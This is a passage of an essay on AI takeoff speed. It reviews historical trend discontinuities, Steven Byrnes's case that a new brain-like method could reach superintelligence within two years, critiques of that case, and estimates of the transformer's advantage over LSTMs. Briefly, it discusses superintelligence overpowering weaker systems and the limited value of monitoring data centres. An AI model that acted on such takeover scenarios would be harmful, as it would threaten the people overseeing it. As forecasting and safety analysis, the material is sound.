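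### Measuring jumps in years of progress

AI Impacts tried to find out how often technologies break their trends. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace and her colleagues expanded until 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge length and the intensity of artificial light. For each new data point, they calculated how many years of earlier progress it represented and subtracted the years that had actually passed:

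size of jump = (new level − last level) ÷ earlier rate − years elapsed

Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and is now 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is worth 95 years. The researchers called a jump moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years and large if it was worth more. They called it robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to show that the new point was well outside it.

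High-temperature superconductors broke the old trend. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below a threshold temperature, which physicists want to be as high as possible. The record had been rising by about 0.41 kelvin (K) a year. In 1986 researchers discovered the first cuprate, a superconducting ceramic with a threshold of around 30 K. In 1987 another cuprate reached just over 90 K. That gain of about 60 K would have taken 146 years at the old rate but took one, which put the record about 145 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts gets 140 years from more exact figures.

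Whether a new technology breaks the old trend can depend heavily on the assumed shape of that trend. Over roughly a thousand years, chemical explosives improved from about half the strength of TNT per unit of weight to about twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. If the old trend was exponential, strength doubled every 500 years, and the jump from 2 to 4,500 equaled 11 doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress. AI Impacts gives about 7,000. If the old trend was linear, strength rose by 0.15% of TNT's strength a year, and the jump equaled about three million years of progress. Nuclear weapons broke the trend in either case, but a smaller jump might break it under only one of these assumptions.

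Because the study subtracts the elapsed time, it counts a jump as zero if a technology stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress at once (AI Impacts, 2019). The catch-up after the plateau in the first section's invented scores would also count as zero. The study can therefore show whether a new technology exceeded the old trend, but its counts leave out sudden recoveries that only return to it.

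Counting in years also sets a very high bar for a field as fast-moving as AI. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow 140,000-fold in ten years. A new paradigm that multiplied the best system's horizon by ten overnight would be about two years ahead of the trend. That would be a dramatic change for anyone working with AI, but it wouldn't count as even a moderate jump in this study.

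### The ten large jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) identifies ten events that each produced a large, robust jump in at least one trend, and describes the circumstances of each. It does not say how often a new kind of technology was responsible, but its descriptions are detailed enough to classify the events roughly.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years | Relation to earlier methods |
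|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Unclear |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 | Much larger ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | New technology |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Early improvement to a new technology |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | More extreme artillery |
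| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | New technology |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | Improved suspension bridge |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New technology |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 | New technology |
| Second cuprate superconductor, 1987 | Temperature | 140 | Early improvement to a new technology |

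Six of the ten cases came from a new paradigm. In four of them, a different kind of technology set the record for the first time, as when aircraft replaced ships or fission replaced chemical explosives. The other two were the second telegraph cable, which came eight years after the first, and the second cuprate, which came one year after the first. The Pyramid of Djoser could be a seventh case, since it was the earliest colossal stone structure in Egypt, but it was also a much larger project than anything before it.

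The other three came from existing methods. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It never filled its holds, lost money for years and ended up laying telegraph cable. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and accepted a small payload and poor accuracy to get that range. In both cases, the builders pushed one feature far beyond what others had considered worthwhile. A company could cause a similar jump in AI without a new method by spending many times more than its competitors on a single training run.

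New paradigms account for most of the large jumps in the study, but many new paradigms caused none. The capacity of communication lines, measured as bandwidth multiplied by distance, rose smoothly from 1840 to 2015 even though optical fibre replaced copper. Penicillin did not cause an abrupt fall in US deaths from syphilis, because earlier treatments had already improved quickly and penicillin's main advantage was that it was much less unpleasant to take.

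Transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which ocean liners reached around 1909. If the aeroplane had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. But early aircraft could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing is about 1,600 miles. Aircraft became faster every year, but this didn't affect the transatlantic speed record until 1919. By then their range was long enough, and they crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

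Missiles followed the same pattern. A missile that coasts for most of its flight needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one that could make the crossing had to be far faster than any aircraft. Grace notes that someone who followed rocket speeds could have predicted the jump. An AI paradigm might also improve steadily for years while it lacked one ability that useful work requires. Its progress would not show up in measures of useful work, but researchers who tested it on simpler tasks could predict the jump.

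### Faster progress after the change

The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump of ten or more years' worth of progress. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a sign that progress will probably stay fast afterwards.

Part of the association comes from how the researchers measured jumps. Suppose a trend rises by one unit a year, then speeds up to 20 units a year, and the next data point comes five years later. The gain of 100 units counts as a 95-year jump, although progress was steady during those five years. The Pyramid of Djoser may be such a case. Grace sees it as the start of a faster period in which Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids in about a century.

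Superconductors partly test Alexander's forecast. The first cuprate was surprising mainly because theory seemed to rule it out. It was 26 years ahead of the trend, a much smaller jump than the one a year later. So cuprates started fairly close to the level older materials had reached, as Alexander would expect. But the record then rose faster than before, reaching about 125 K by 1988. AI Impacts puts the new rate at 5.7 K a year, 14 times the old one.

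Land speed records followed a similar course. Shortly after the first jet-propelled car, the record went from rising by 1.8 miles an hour per year to rising by 164, but no single record was ten years ahead of the trend across all vehicles. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the invention of the printing press and every 43 years after it. In these cases, the new technology started near the old trend and then rose above it.

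A faster rate of improvement can matter more for takeoff than a sudden jump in capabilities. If a new AI method matched language models on its first day and then improved 14 times as fast, it would make five years of progress at the old rate in a little over four months. Takeoff would be very fast even without a jump.

### Why the ten events give no base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust jump. Because the researchers were looking for jumps, this is not the chance that an ordinary technology will have one. They collected about ninety suggestions from questions on Facebook and Quora, personal contacts, a bounty, and image searches for abrupt graphs. About fifty remained unexamined or unfinished. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends.

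Other problems bias the estimate downward. The researchers followed some trends for only a limited period, so they may have missed jumps outside it. The average rate of large, robust jumps was about 0.1% per trend per year, but some trends stretch over thousands of years with few reliable records. A technology that many people are actively developing could have a higher rate. Large, robust jumps accounted for an average of 14% of progress in the trends studied, which seems high for such rare events, though that figure has the same selection problem.

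The relevant number for a plateau in AI is the chance of a jump when a new paradigm replaces a stalled one. The study can't be used to estimate this, because the researchers started from suspected jumps and then looked at their causes. A better study would select cases where one technology replaced another, without knowing how performance changed, and then count how many exceeded the old trend. It would also need to record how long each old technology had stalled, since a jump after a long stall may only make up for lost progress.

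### The choice of measure

Whether an event was a jump often depends on what one measures. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the previous trend in energy per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in the cost of a given explosive effect. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if the growth rate was rising towards a limit in the late 1860s, as naval records suggest. The first telegraph cable was a huge advance for short messages, but it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

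Yudkowsky sees this flexibility as a weakness in the case for continuity. After any sudden event, someone can find an aspect of it that changed smoothly, so the claim that progress is continuous may not rule anything out. Claims of discontinuity have the same problem, because a narrow enough measure will jump whenever anyone tries something unusual.

The study found more jumps in product features, such as a ship's size, than in product performance, meaning measures close to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. The 16 trends in features averaged 4.6 jumps each, including two large ones. The six trends in performance had two jumps in total, neither of them large. This fits Christiano's argument that progress is steadier where many people are trying to improve the thing being measured. But six trends is a small sample, and Grace lists the effect of effort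 on jumps as a question for further research.

Christiano proposed measuring AI progress by how quickly the compute needed for a given task falls, or by how much the results of a fixed investment improve. Yudkowsky found the compute measure interesting but doubted it would track anything important. For takeoff, the relevant measure is what AI systems can do, which can change abruptly even when costs don't. The first atomic bombs may have been no cheaper per unit of explosive energy than ordinary bombs, but they let a single aircraft destroy a city.

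## The case for a sudden jump from a new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects the next paradigm to leave the old trend far behind. He thinks a small group could take it from obscurity to superintelligence in two years or less. His argument in *Foom & Doom 1*, which he published in June 2025 and added to in July 2026, has five steps:

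1. Language models will never reach superintelligence, even with more reinforcement learning, more kinds of data and better supporting software.
2. A simpler and much more powerful learning method exists, because the human cortex uses one.
3. Once somebody finds that method, about one consumer graphics card will be enough to train a human-level AI with it.
4. Only 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate the method's first impressive results from superintelligence.
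5. That stretch will therefore take between zero and two years, even if AI systems do none of the research.

The argument attributes the sudden jump to the discovery of a missing idea, so it doesn't depend on a plateau. Language models could keep improving until the new method overtakes them. Hardware accumulated over the years would let the method's developers run more copies, but a method that needs so little computing power would reach superintelligence quickly even without the extra copies. A plateau would matter mainly because it might lead more researchers to look for the idea.

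### Evidence from the brain

The second step has the best support. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes describes it as a nearly uniform learning algorithm that starts from a random state, and considers it the main source of human intelligence. Even if he is wrong about the cortex, the plan for the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome. With that one brain design, people went from living on the savannah to farming and building computers and rockets. At least one learning method can therefore produce these achievements, and nobody yet knows how it works.

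It is less clear that the method is simple enough for a small group to put together quickly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the essay, thinks the brain looks far more complex than a language model. He adds that even a simple core can take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years of research. Another commenter suspects that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does and that the missing ingredient lies elsewhere in the brain. If so, developers might add it to a language model as one more improvement to existing systems.

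Researchers also disagree about whether people learn more efficiently than machines. Byrnes estimates that a language model trains on tens of thousands of human lifetimes' worth of data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that AI has improved mainly through more and better data, and sees little clear progress in how much models learn from a given amount. That fits Byrnes's view that people have a learning method that language models lack.

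*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) offers another explanation for the difference, which is that a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent almost two decades learning about the world. The post compares those years to pretraining. One commenter adds that people's performance is less impressive when researchers redesign a task so that this earlier knowledge no longer helps. A reply, apparently by Byrnes, accepts the point about driving but says his own point was that AGI as he defines it doesn't exist yet. If earlier knowledge explains most of the difference, though, the brain is weaker evidence that a better algorithm exists.

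### Why nobody would have found it yet

Companies have spent billions of dollars on AI, which is a reason to doubt that a much better method remains undiscovered. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and a new shape of baseball bat that became known in 2025. A closer comparison is the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved mathematical problem with a $1 million prize, which may still turn out to have a short proof. He also cites causal inference, where confusion lasted for decades until Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple framework.

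These examples show that capable people can miss an elegant idea for a long time, but they don't make it likely that AI has one still to be discovered. Byrnes bases that claim on the cortex.

Another objection is that a new method would just be another kind of machine learning, with no special consequences for takeoff. Byrnes replies that methods differ greatly in how much they gain from compute. A well-known 2020 paper on scaling laws plotted performance against model size for transformers and for LSTMs, an older network design, and the curves differed. He expects the next method to have its own curve and to be much harder to make safe.

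The LSTM comparison shows that curves can differ, but a thousandfold difference is a much larger claim. A commenter pointed out that several newer designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and most gains come from scale. Someone replied that the shared bottleneck may belong to the whole approach. If so, the results for these designs are weak evidence about a method outside that approach.

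### Training on one graphics card

Byrnes expects human-level AI to need a thousand times less training compute than the language models of 2022. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his figure is about 2 × 10²² FLOP. That is 200,000 times less than the training run Nesov thought possible in 2026. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten chips working at their peak would need about 23 days. Byrnes expects researchers to use around ten such chips and finish in a couple of weeks.

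The figures are consistent with each other, but Byrnes says he won't defend them in the essay. He bases them largely on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and refers readers to an earlier post on hardware. A commenter estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that a training run of that size cost about $200,000 in 2025. Byrnes's figure is one-fifteenth as many operations, which would put the cost at about $13,000.

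Another commenter objects that operations per second are the wrong measure. The brain has an enormous number of connections, many of them long, and a graphics card calculates much faster than it can move data. A network with the brain's pattern of connections might therefore run poorly on a few chips, even if the chips could do the arithmetic fast enough.

Greenblatt accepts that training could eventually require very little compute, but he expects early versions of a new method to be inefficient and to work first on the largest clusters. He predicts that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a much bigger cluster will have trained a system that automates large parts of AI research. Takeoff would then be visible well before training required so little compute.

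### Learning without imitation

Byrnes counts his 0 to 30 person-years from the moment a method becomes "relevant at all", meaning that many people see it as a path to AGI in the near future or that it does valuable intellectual work. He expects most of the difficulty to come before then. Until shortly before superintelligence, the new method could resemble probabilistic programming today, which has enthusiasts and a few commercial uses but attracts little attention.

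Language models passed this threshold early because they learn by imitation. A model that has often seen a particular reply follow a question will tend to give that reply. Imitation quickly gives the model a broad range of human skills, but Byrnes thinks it also limits the model to roughly what humans already know. People learn from each other differently. If Bob says something that Alice doesn't understand, she will usually ask what he means rather than repeat it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can create one, as deaf children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

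A system that learns more like a person would have to reach human understanding without copying it. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman then takes very little more. He thinks any flaw that would keep a brain-like system below superintelligence would also have prevented it from using language and doing useful work.

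Investors and users will ignore a new method until it does something language models can't. This gets harder as language models improve, so the new method could stay obscure for longer, and people would have less warning between its first impressive result and superintelligence.

*Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, proposes a training method that might behave this way. Developers would train a very large network with unusually big adjustments. The network would perform poorly until near the end of training, then learn to generalise well from little data. Because this is only a proposal, it is evidence that someone else has imagined a similar path, but not that the method would work.

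Greenblatt answers the AlphaZero comparison with figures from AlphaGo Zero, a related program that played only Go. Between hours 15 and 40 of training, with less than a threefold increase in compute, its rating rose from about that of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above that of the best. But he warns that timings from a single training run can make progress look faster than it is. He estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much compute.

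For AI systems that match top human experts in general, he expects smaller gains, about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in compute. The same climb, from 2 to 7.5 standard deviations above the median person, would then require almost 40,000 times as much compute. That would take about four years if effective compute grew twelvefold each year, through a fourfold increase in hardware and a threefold increase in algorithmic efficiency.

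How much this slows takeoff depends on the third step. If human-level training needed only 2 × 10²² FLOP, existing data centres could supply 40,000 times as much, or about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A laboratory could then scale up that far without waiting for new chips, provided the training could use all the existing ones at once. If the first human-level system already filled a large data centre, the laboratory would have to wait for more hardware or better algorithms.

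Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new method with imitation. The brain may not imitate in the way language models do, but a modified version of the method could learn from enormous amounts of human text and become useful earlier, at a lower level of ability. Byrnes replies that imitation would hinder understanding, as it would if Alice automatically repeated whatever Bob said. Greenblatt answers that language models get more from imitation than this suggests, since training on miscellaneous code improves them in many other contexts. Experiments could test this disagreement once a working version of the new method exists.

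### What could slow the last stretch

A new method will improve gradually after its first success only if something holds it back, and Byrnes challenges his critics to name that obstacle. It would have to leave the method impressive enough to look like a path to AGI, yet keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. Byrnes can't think of one, and he lists many easy ways to improve on a human-level system, such as adding neurons, running it faster and making many copies that share what they learn.

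Greenblatt suggests that a first version might be inefficient, needing a thousand times as much compute as a human brain to match top experts, though it would already do better at certain tasks. Closing that gap would take substantial research. It would last more than six years if efficiency improved threefold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for current algorithms. In an addition from July 2026, Byrnes rejects the comparison with current algorithms. He thinks language models have gone through a long series of improvements because they depend on data and compute, and he doesn't expect brain-like AI to share that dependence.

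Another commenter proposes the brain might use around 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover. Evolution improves organisms in small steps, so each innovation probably helped when it appeared. Researchers who had found a few might build an AI about as capable as an unskilled person, or more capable but extremely expensive, and then spend years looking for the rest.

Byrnes replies that a partly built system would do nothing language models can't, so it wouldn't count as relevant yet. He is defending his forecast partly by how he defines its starting point, since years of slow progress below the level of language models would still be consistent with it. Another commenter gives a more substantial reason why the last piece might matter most. People developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone copying a modern engine part by part might have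 nothing that worked until they added the last part. The same could happen to researchers copying the brain.

If they get stuck, Byrnes expects them to draw on about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. He argues that once people understand the brain's main algorithm, they can interpret these findings and use them quickly. Greenblatt considers that possible but unlikely, especially before AI can automate research. The fourth step therefore depends mainly on Byrnes's judgement that no serious bottleneck remains.

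### Two routes to a fast takeoff

*AI 2027* also describes a rise to superintelligence within months, but for a different reason. In Bostrom's relation, progress is fast when effort is large or when recalcitrance, the difficulty of further improvement, is low. As Byrnes describes the scenario, improvement gets steadily harder, but AI systems increase the research effort even faster, and the whole rise takes millions of person-years of work. Byrnes himself expects recalcitrance to be so low after the discovery that ordinary effort will be enough.

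As a hypothetical example, if superintelligence needed 30 person-years of research, a team of 15 would finish in two years. If it needed two million person-years, 2,000 researchers would take a thousand years, and finishing in one year would require AI labour equal to two million researchers. A shortage of chips would badly slow the larger project but hardly affect the smaller one. If language models stalled before they could automate research, that would block the route in *AI 2027* but not Byrnes's.

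Training time could also slow Byrnes's route, since a person takes about two decades to grow up. He assumes that an AI can learn more than a hundred times as fast. A hundredfold speedup would cut 20 years to about ten weeks, and the couple of weeks he expects would require a speedup of about 500 times. He thinks researchers would make training faster and split it across many chips before attempting a full run, because nobody would want to wait a year. At the low end of his forecast, a single run passes both thresholds in the same week.

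AI systems might find the new method themselves, in which case the discovery would be part of a longer period of automated research. Byrnes doubts they will, and in 2025 he compared language models to PyTorch, a common programming library for AI, as a useful tool that leaves the discovery to people. METR's later estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research suggests language models may be a very powerful tool, though the estimate covers only well-defined tasks within the existing paradigm.

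He adds that he hardly cares who makes the discovery, since he worries more about the period after it. But who makes the discovery would affect the size of the jump. If language models could invent a new paradigm, they would probably have changed the economy and much of science by then, and society might be better prepared for the new AI.

Byrnes expects no such preparation. In his central forecast, superintelligence appears before anyone has deployed the new method, in a world much like today's. Tens of thousands of groups could then afford to train a superintelligence, so he thinks monitoring large data centres would help only a little. A leading group that kept its algorithms secret could choose to go slowly, but he expects this to gain months at best.

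He thinks five years of widely deployed, roughly human-level AI wouldn't change the danger much either, because the later superintelligence could still outbid or overpower those weaker systems.

### Language models in 2026

In the essay, Byrnes states the first step without arguing for it. When critics say that language models will reach superintelligence before any other method is ready, he answers that language models never will and that everyone should find out quite soon, though he says he could be wrong. He gave more of his reasons in 2026, in several posts and a February interview.

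He said in the interview that he had never had a firm view on how quickly language models would improve but that, if pressed, he supposed he was surprised by how strong the systems of 2026 were. He also gave up the word "plateau". In June he pointed out that each new version of the chess program Stockfish beats the last, yet chess programs are not going to take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at many things while remaining bad at others that matter more. This claim is harder to refute than the claim of a plateau, because a rise in a general score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index is not evidence against it.

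Byrnes thinks the main ability language models lack is open-ended learning. People can spend months getting used to a new concept and then build the next one on top of it. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so whatever it works out later has to fit into its context, the text it can use at one time. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a data centre for a century with no new data. He doubts they would develop new sciences, whereas humanity invented all of its sciences without outside help.

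Developers could try to get around this by training each model on what the last one learned. A commenter suggests that a million copies could each gather a week of experience for their successor. Byrnes thinks this would eventually make the models worse. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that a model produces text *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability after further training, then training on its own output minimises

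−Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*)

This is smallest when *q* = *p*, so with unlimited samples and ideal training, the model does not change. If it generates text with a setting that favours its more likely answers, it becomes more confident without learning anything. Suppose it gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and the setting squares these probabilities before rescaling them. Over three rounds, the first answer's share rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, whether or not it is correct.

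Some process therefore has to select which model output is worth learning from. Byrnes expects models to keep some of their mistakes and build on them. A commenter replies that agents could run experiments and consult people before anyone used their conclusions for training. Reinforcement learning already relies on automatic checks in mathematics and programming, so the uncertainty is greatest in fields where no program can check the answer.

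In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that a model can't pick up continual learning by imitating people. One commenter objects that a system that acquires new knowledge by any means is still learning, even if it keeps that knowledge in a database. Another cites work the company Sakana published in February 2026 on updating a language model almost instantly from a document. Such updates address only part of the problem, because a model also has to produce ideas worth storing.

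Byrnes's case also depends on how much of language models' ability still comes from imitation, now that developers use so much reinforcement learning. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he argues that most of it does, partly because reinforcement learning supplies little information. A long attempt that ends in success or failure gives at most one bit, while one word fragment chosen from 100,000 possibilities can give up to 17. He also cites evidence that the model before reinforcement learning can usually find the same solution within a thousand tries, which would make the contribution of reinforcement learning about ten bits.

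Commenters doubt that anyone can put a firm limit on reinforcement learning's contribution. One accepts that models get their basic concepts from pretraining but thinks reinforcement learning then changes those concepts by amounts nobody has measured. Another cites a 2025 paper in which Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can sometimes create entirely new abilities, and expects the influence of reinforcement learning to grow in 2026 and 2027.

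The growing use of AI in mathematics research in 2026 suggests that language models can help with work beyond their training data, but the leading models still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Neither result tests whether a model can build on its own discoveries for months. Byrnes has described one such test. He thinks that if he spent a year inventing an unusual programming language and kept it off the internet, he would still use it better than an AI coding agent.

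### Tests and odds

Observations could disprove each step of the argument, though some of those observations would come only after the discovery.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Language models will never reach superintelligence | A language model spends months developing a new field and building on its own results, without new human data |
| The cortex uses a simpler, stronger method | Known algorithms learn as fast as people when both start with the same knowledge |
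| One graphics card is enough for training | The first brain-like AI to reach human level needs a data centre, and years of work don't reduce the cost much |
| 0 to 30 person-years remain after the first impressive results | An AI that learns without imitation does valuable work that language models can't, then needs hundreds of person-years to reach superintelligence |
| The final rise takes 0 to 2 years | Such an AI stays below superintelligence for several years although well-funded teams are trying to improve it |

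Greenblatt thinks the record so far counts somewhat against a sudden jump. People who expected gradual progress predicted huge investment in AI before superintelligence, while Yudkowsky expected little economic effect beforehand. Greenblatt treats the investment since then as evidence of about two to one for the gradual view. Someone who had given a sudden jump a 90% chance should lower it to about 82%. This evidence counts less against Byrnes's version, because he expects language models to become cheaper and far more widespread before a different method overtakes them.

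In 2025 Greenblatt gave a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100-equivalents would take an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. This scenario is much narrower than Byrnes's forecast, which allows up to two years. Greenblatt put the chance of a sudden gain worth at least two years of AI progress at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research and 20% at any point before very advanced superintelligence. He thinks many people in AI safety underrate this possibility.

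He thinks there is about a 65% chance that AGI, if it arrives before 2035, will come mainly from scaled-up language models, though he could imagine revising this to anything between 30% and 90%. A commenter under the essay puts the chance of AGI within ten years at about 20% if progress in language models stalls, depending on the kind of stall. On that estimate, a stall would probably delay AGI beyond 2035, however quickly AI improved once the new method worked.

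## What earlier changes of method did to AI progress

Language models have gone through two large changes of method. Around 2017 researchers began to replace recurrent networks with transformers, and in September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Neither followed a long plateau, but the available measurements are detailed enough to estimate how large a jump each caused and how much larger that jump might have been if the method had arrived later.

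### From recurrent networks to transformers

A recurrent network processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier tokens. The LSTM was the leading recurrent design. A transformer compares each token directly with the earlier ones, and during training it can process a whole passage at once.

In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language model pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They measured each invention by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method needs to reach the same result.

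The researchers first ran ablations, experiments that change one component of a system at a time. They replaced modern components of a small transformer (3.6 million parameters) with older ones and measured how much more compute the model then needed. The largest gain was only 1.87x, from moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range.

All the tested changes together, including the replacement of the LSTM, gave a gain of 7.9x, whereas multiplying the separate results would have predicted 21.7x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T. Testing parts one by one therefore exaggerates what each contributed. They added published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better training text and better ways of dividing words into tokens, which brought the total to about 76x and left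 a factor of 290 unexplained.

Their explanation is that some inventions are scale-dependent improvements, meaning that their advantage over the old method grows with the compute used. To test this, they trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results of each design:

loss − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−α)

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and *C* is training compute. The constant 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A larger α means extra compute lowers the loss more.

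| Design | *A* | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer with early components | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Transformer with modern components | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The modern components hardly changed α, but the switch from LSTMs to transformers raised it by a third. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023. At that scale, replacing LSTMs yields a 352x gain, rebalancing model size and training data yields 3.7x, and everything else yields 2.6x. The product is about 3,360x, within a factor of seven of the original estimate.

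### If the transformer had come later

The fitted curves also show how the size of the jump depends on when a method arrives. Setting the losses of the LSTM and the early transformer equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with *C*:

LSTM compute ÷ transformer compute ≈ 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ × *C*^0.33

Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the transformer's advantage. The table's last column converts that advantage into years of growth in training compute at 4.1x a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use.

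| Compute when the transformer arrives (FLOP) | Advantage over the LSTM | Years of compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 14x | 1.9 |
| 10¹⁸ | 62x | 2.9 |
| 10²⁰ | 280x | 4.0 |
| 10²² | 1,300x | 5.1 |
| 10²⁴ | 5,800x | 6.1 |

If researchers adopt the transformer at 10¹⁸ FLOP and compute then grows 4.1x a year, the transformer's efficiency advantage over LSTMs starts at 62x and grows by about 60% a year, even if nobody invents anything else. Measured against LSTMs, this growth looks like a steady flow of better algorithms, although there is no algorithmic progress relative to the first transformers.

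Suppose nobody thinks of the transformer until LSTM training runs have reached 10²⁴ FLOP, almost ten years later at that rate of growth. The first large transformer then gives a jump equal to about six years of compute growth instead of three, so each year of delay adds about four months to the jump. If its developers find good settings right away, it reaches the same level as if the transformer had been in use all along.

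The jump grows only because compute grew. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP for those ten years, the advantage would still have been 62x when the transformer arrived. A scale-dependent method makes an overhang more powerful because the accumulated hardware increases both the method's advantage and the number of copies its developers can run.

Measured by loss, however, the delay would hardly affect the jump. The fitted losses of the two designs differ by 0.54 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and by 0.51 at 10²². The transformer's advantage in compute grows because further reductions in loss take so much more compute, especially for the LSTM. These curves don't show what a model learns to do as its loss falls, which determines whether the late transformer would look far more capable to its users.

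### How far the small experiments can be trusted

The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. The largest runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate the curves to about 100,000 times more compute. Over that range, small errors in α greatly change the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two values of α by a quarter in either direction, holding fixed the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x.

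The LSTM's α may also be too low, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well but few have studied how to scale LSTMs. With equally careful tuning, LSTMs might have kept up better. The 22,000x figure may be off too, since Whitfill has argued that selection bias may have inflated such estimates by about a factor of ten. If he is right, the true figure is about 2,200x, which is less than the reconstruction's 3,360x.

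So the near agreement between the two totals is weak evidence. The finding that transformers gain more from compute is better supported. It holds within the range of the experiments, where the curves fit closely, and an earlier study of speech models found the same difference between the two designs.

### Finding a scale-dependent method

A method whose advantage appears only in large runs is hard to recognise in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a shortage of compute could therefore keep researchers from discovering better algorithms as well as benefiting from them. Some methods might even perform worse than existing ones in small tests. If such methods are common, Alexander's forecast that a replacement will start near the level of language models is less reliable.

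One earlier change of method corrected the balance between model size and training data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models, and in 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that training data should grow as fast as model size. By the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, the better balance saves almost no compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, but it gives a gain of about 3.7x at 1.3 × 10²² and 11x at 3 × 10²³. The mistake wasted more compute as training runs grew, and researchers found it within two years. If this is typical, developers will usually discover scale-dependent improvements when those improvements begin to matter, before they can cause a large jump.

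Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that more compute makes a good method easier to notice, even when it is tested badly. If nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026, a poor implementation of it that year might still beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, while a good one would beat it by 1,000. A long delay therefore requires that nobody tries the method at all. That is more plausible for an idea from outside machine learning, such as the one Byrnes expects, than for a new arrangement of familiar parts.

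Scale-dependent methods also change the forecast for a plateau caused by a compute shortage. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, slower compute growth reduces algorithmic progress only gradually. But if much of the measured progress comes from existing methods whose advantage grows with the size of training runs, that progress will slow as soon as training runs stop growing.

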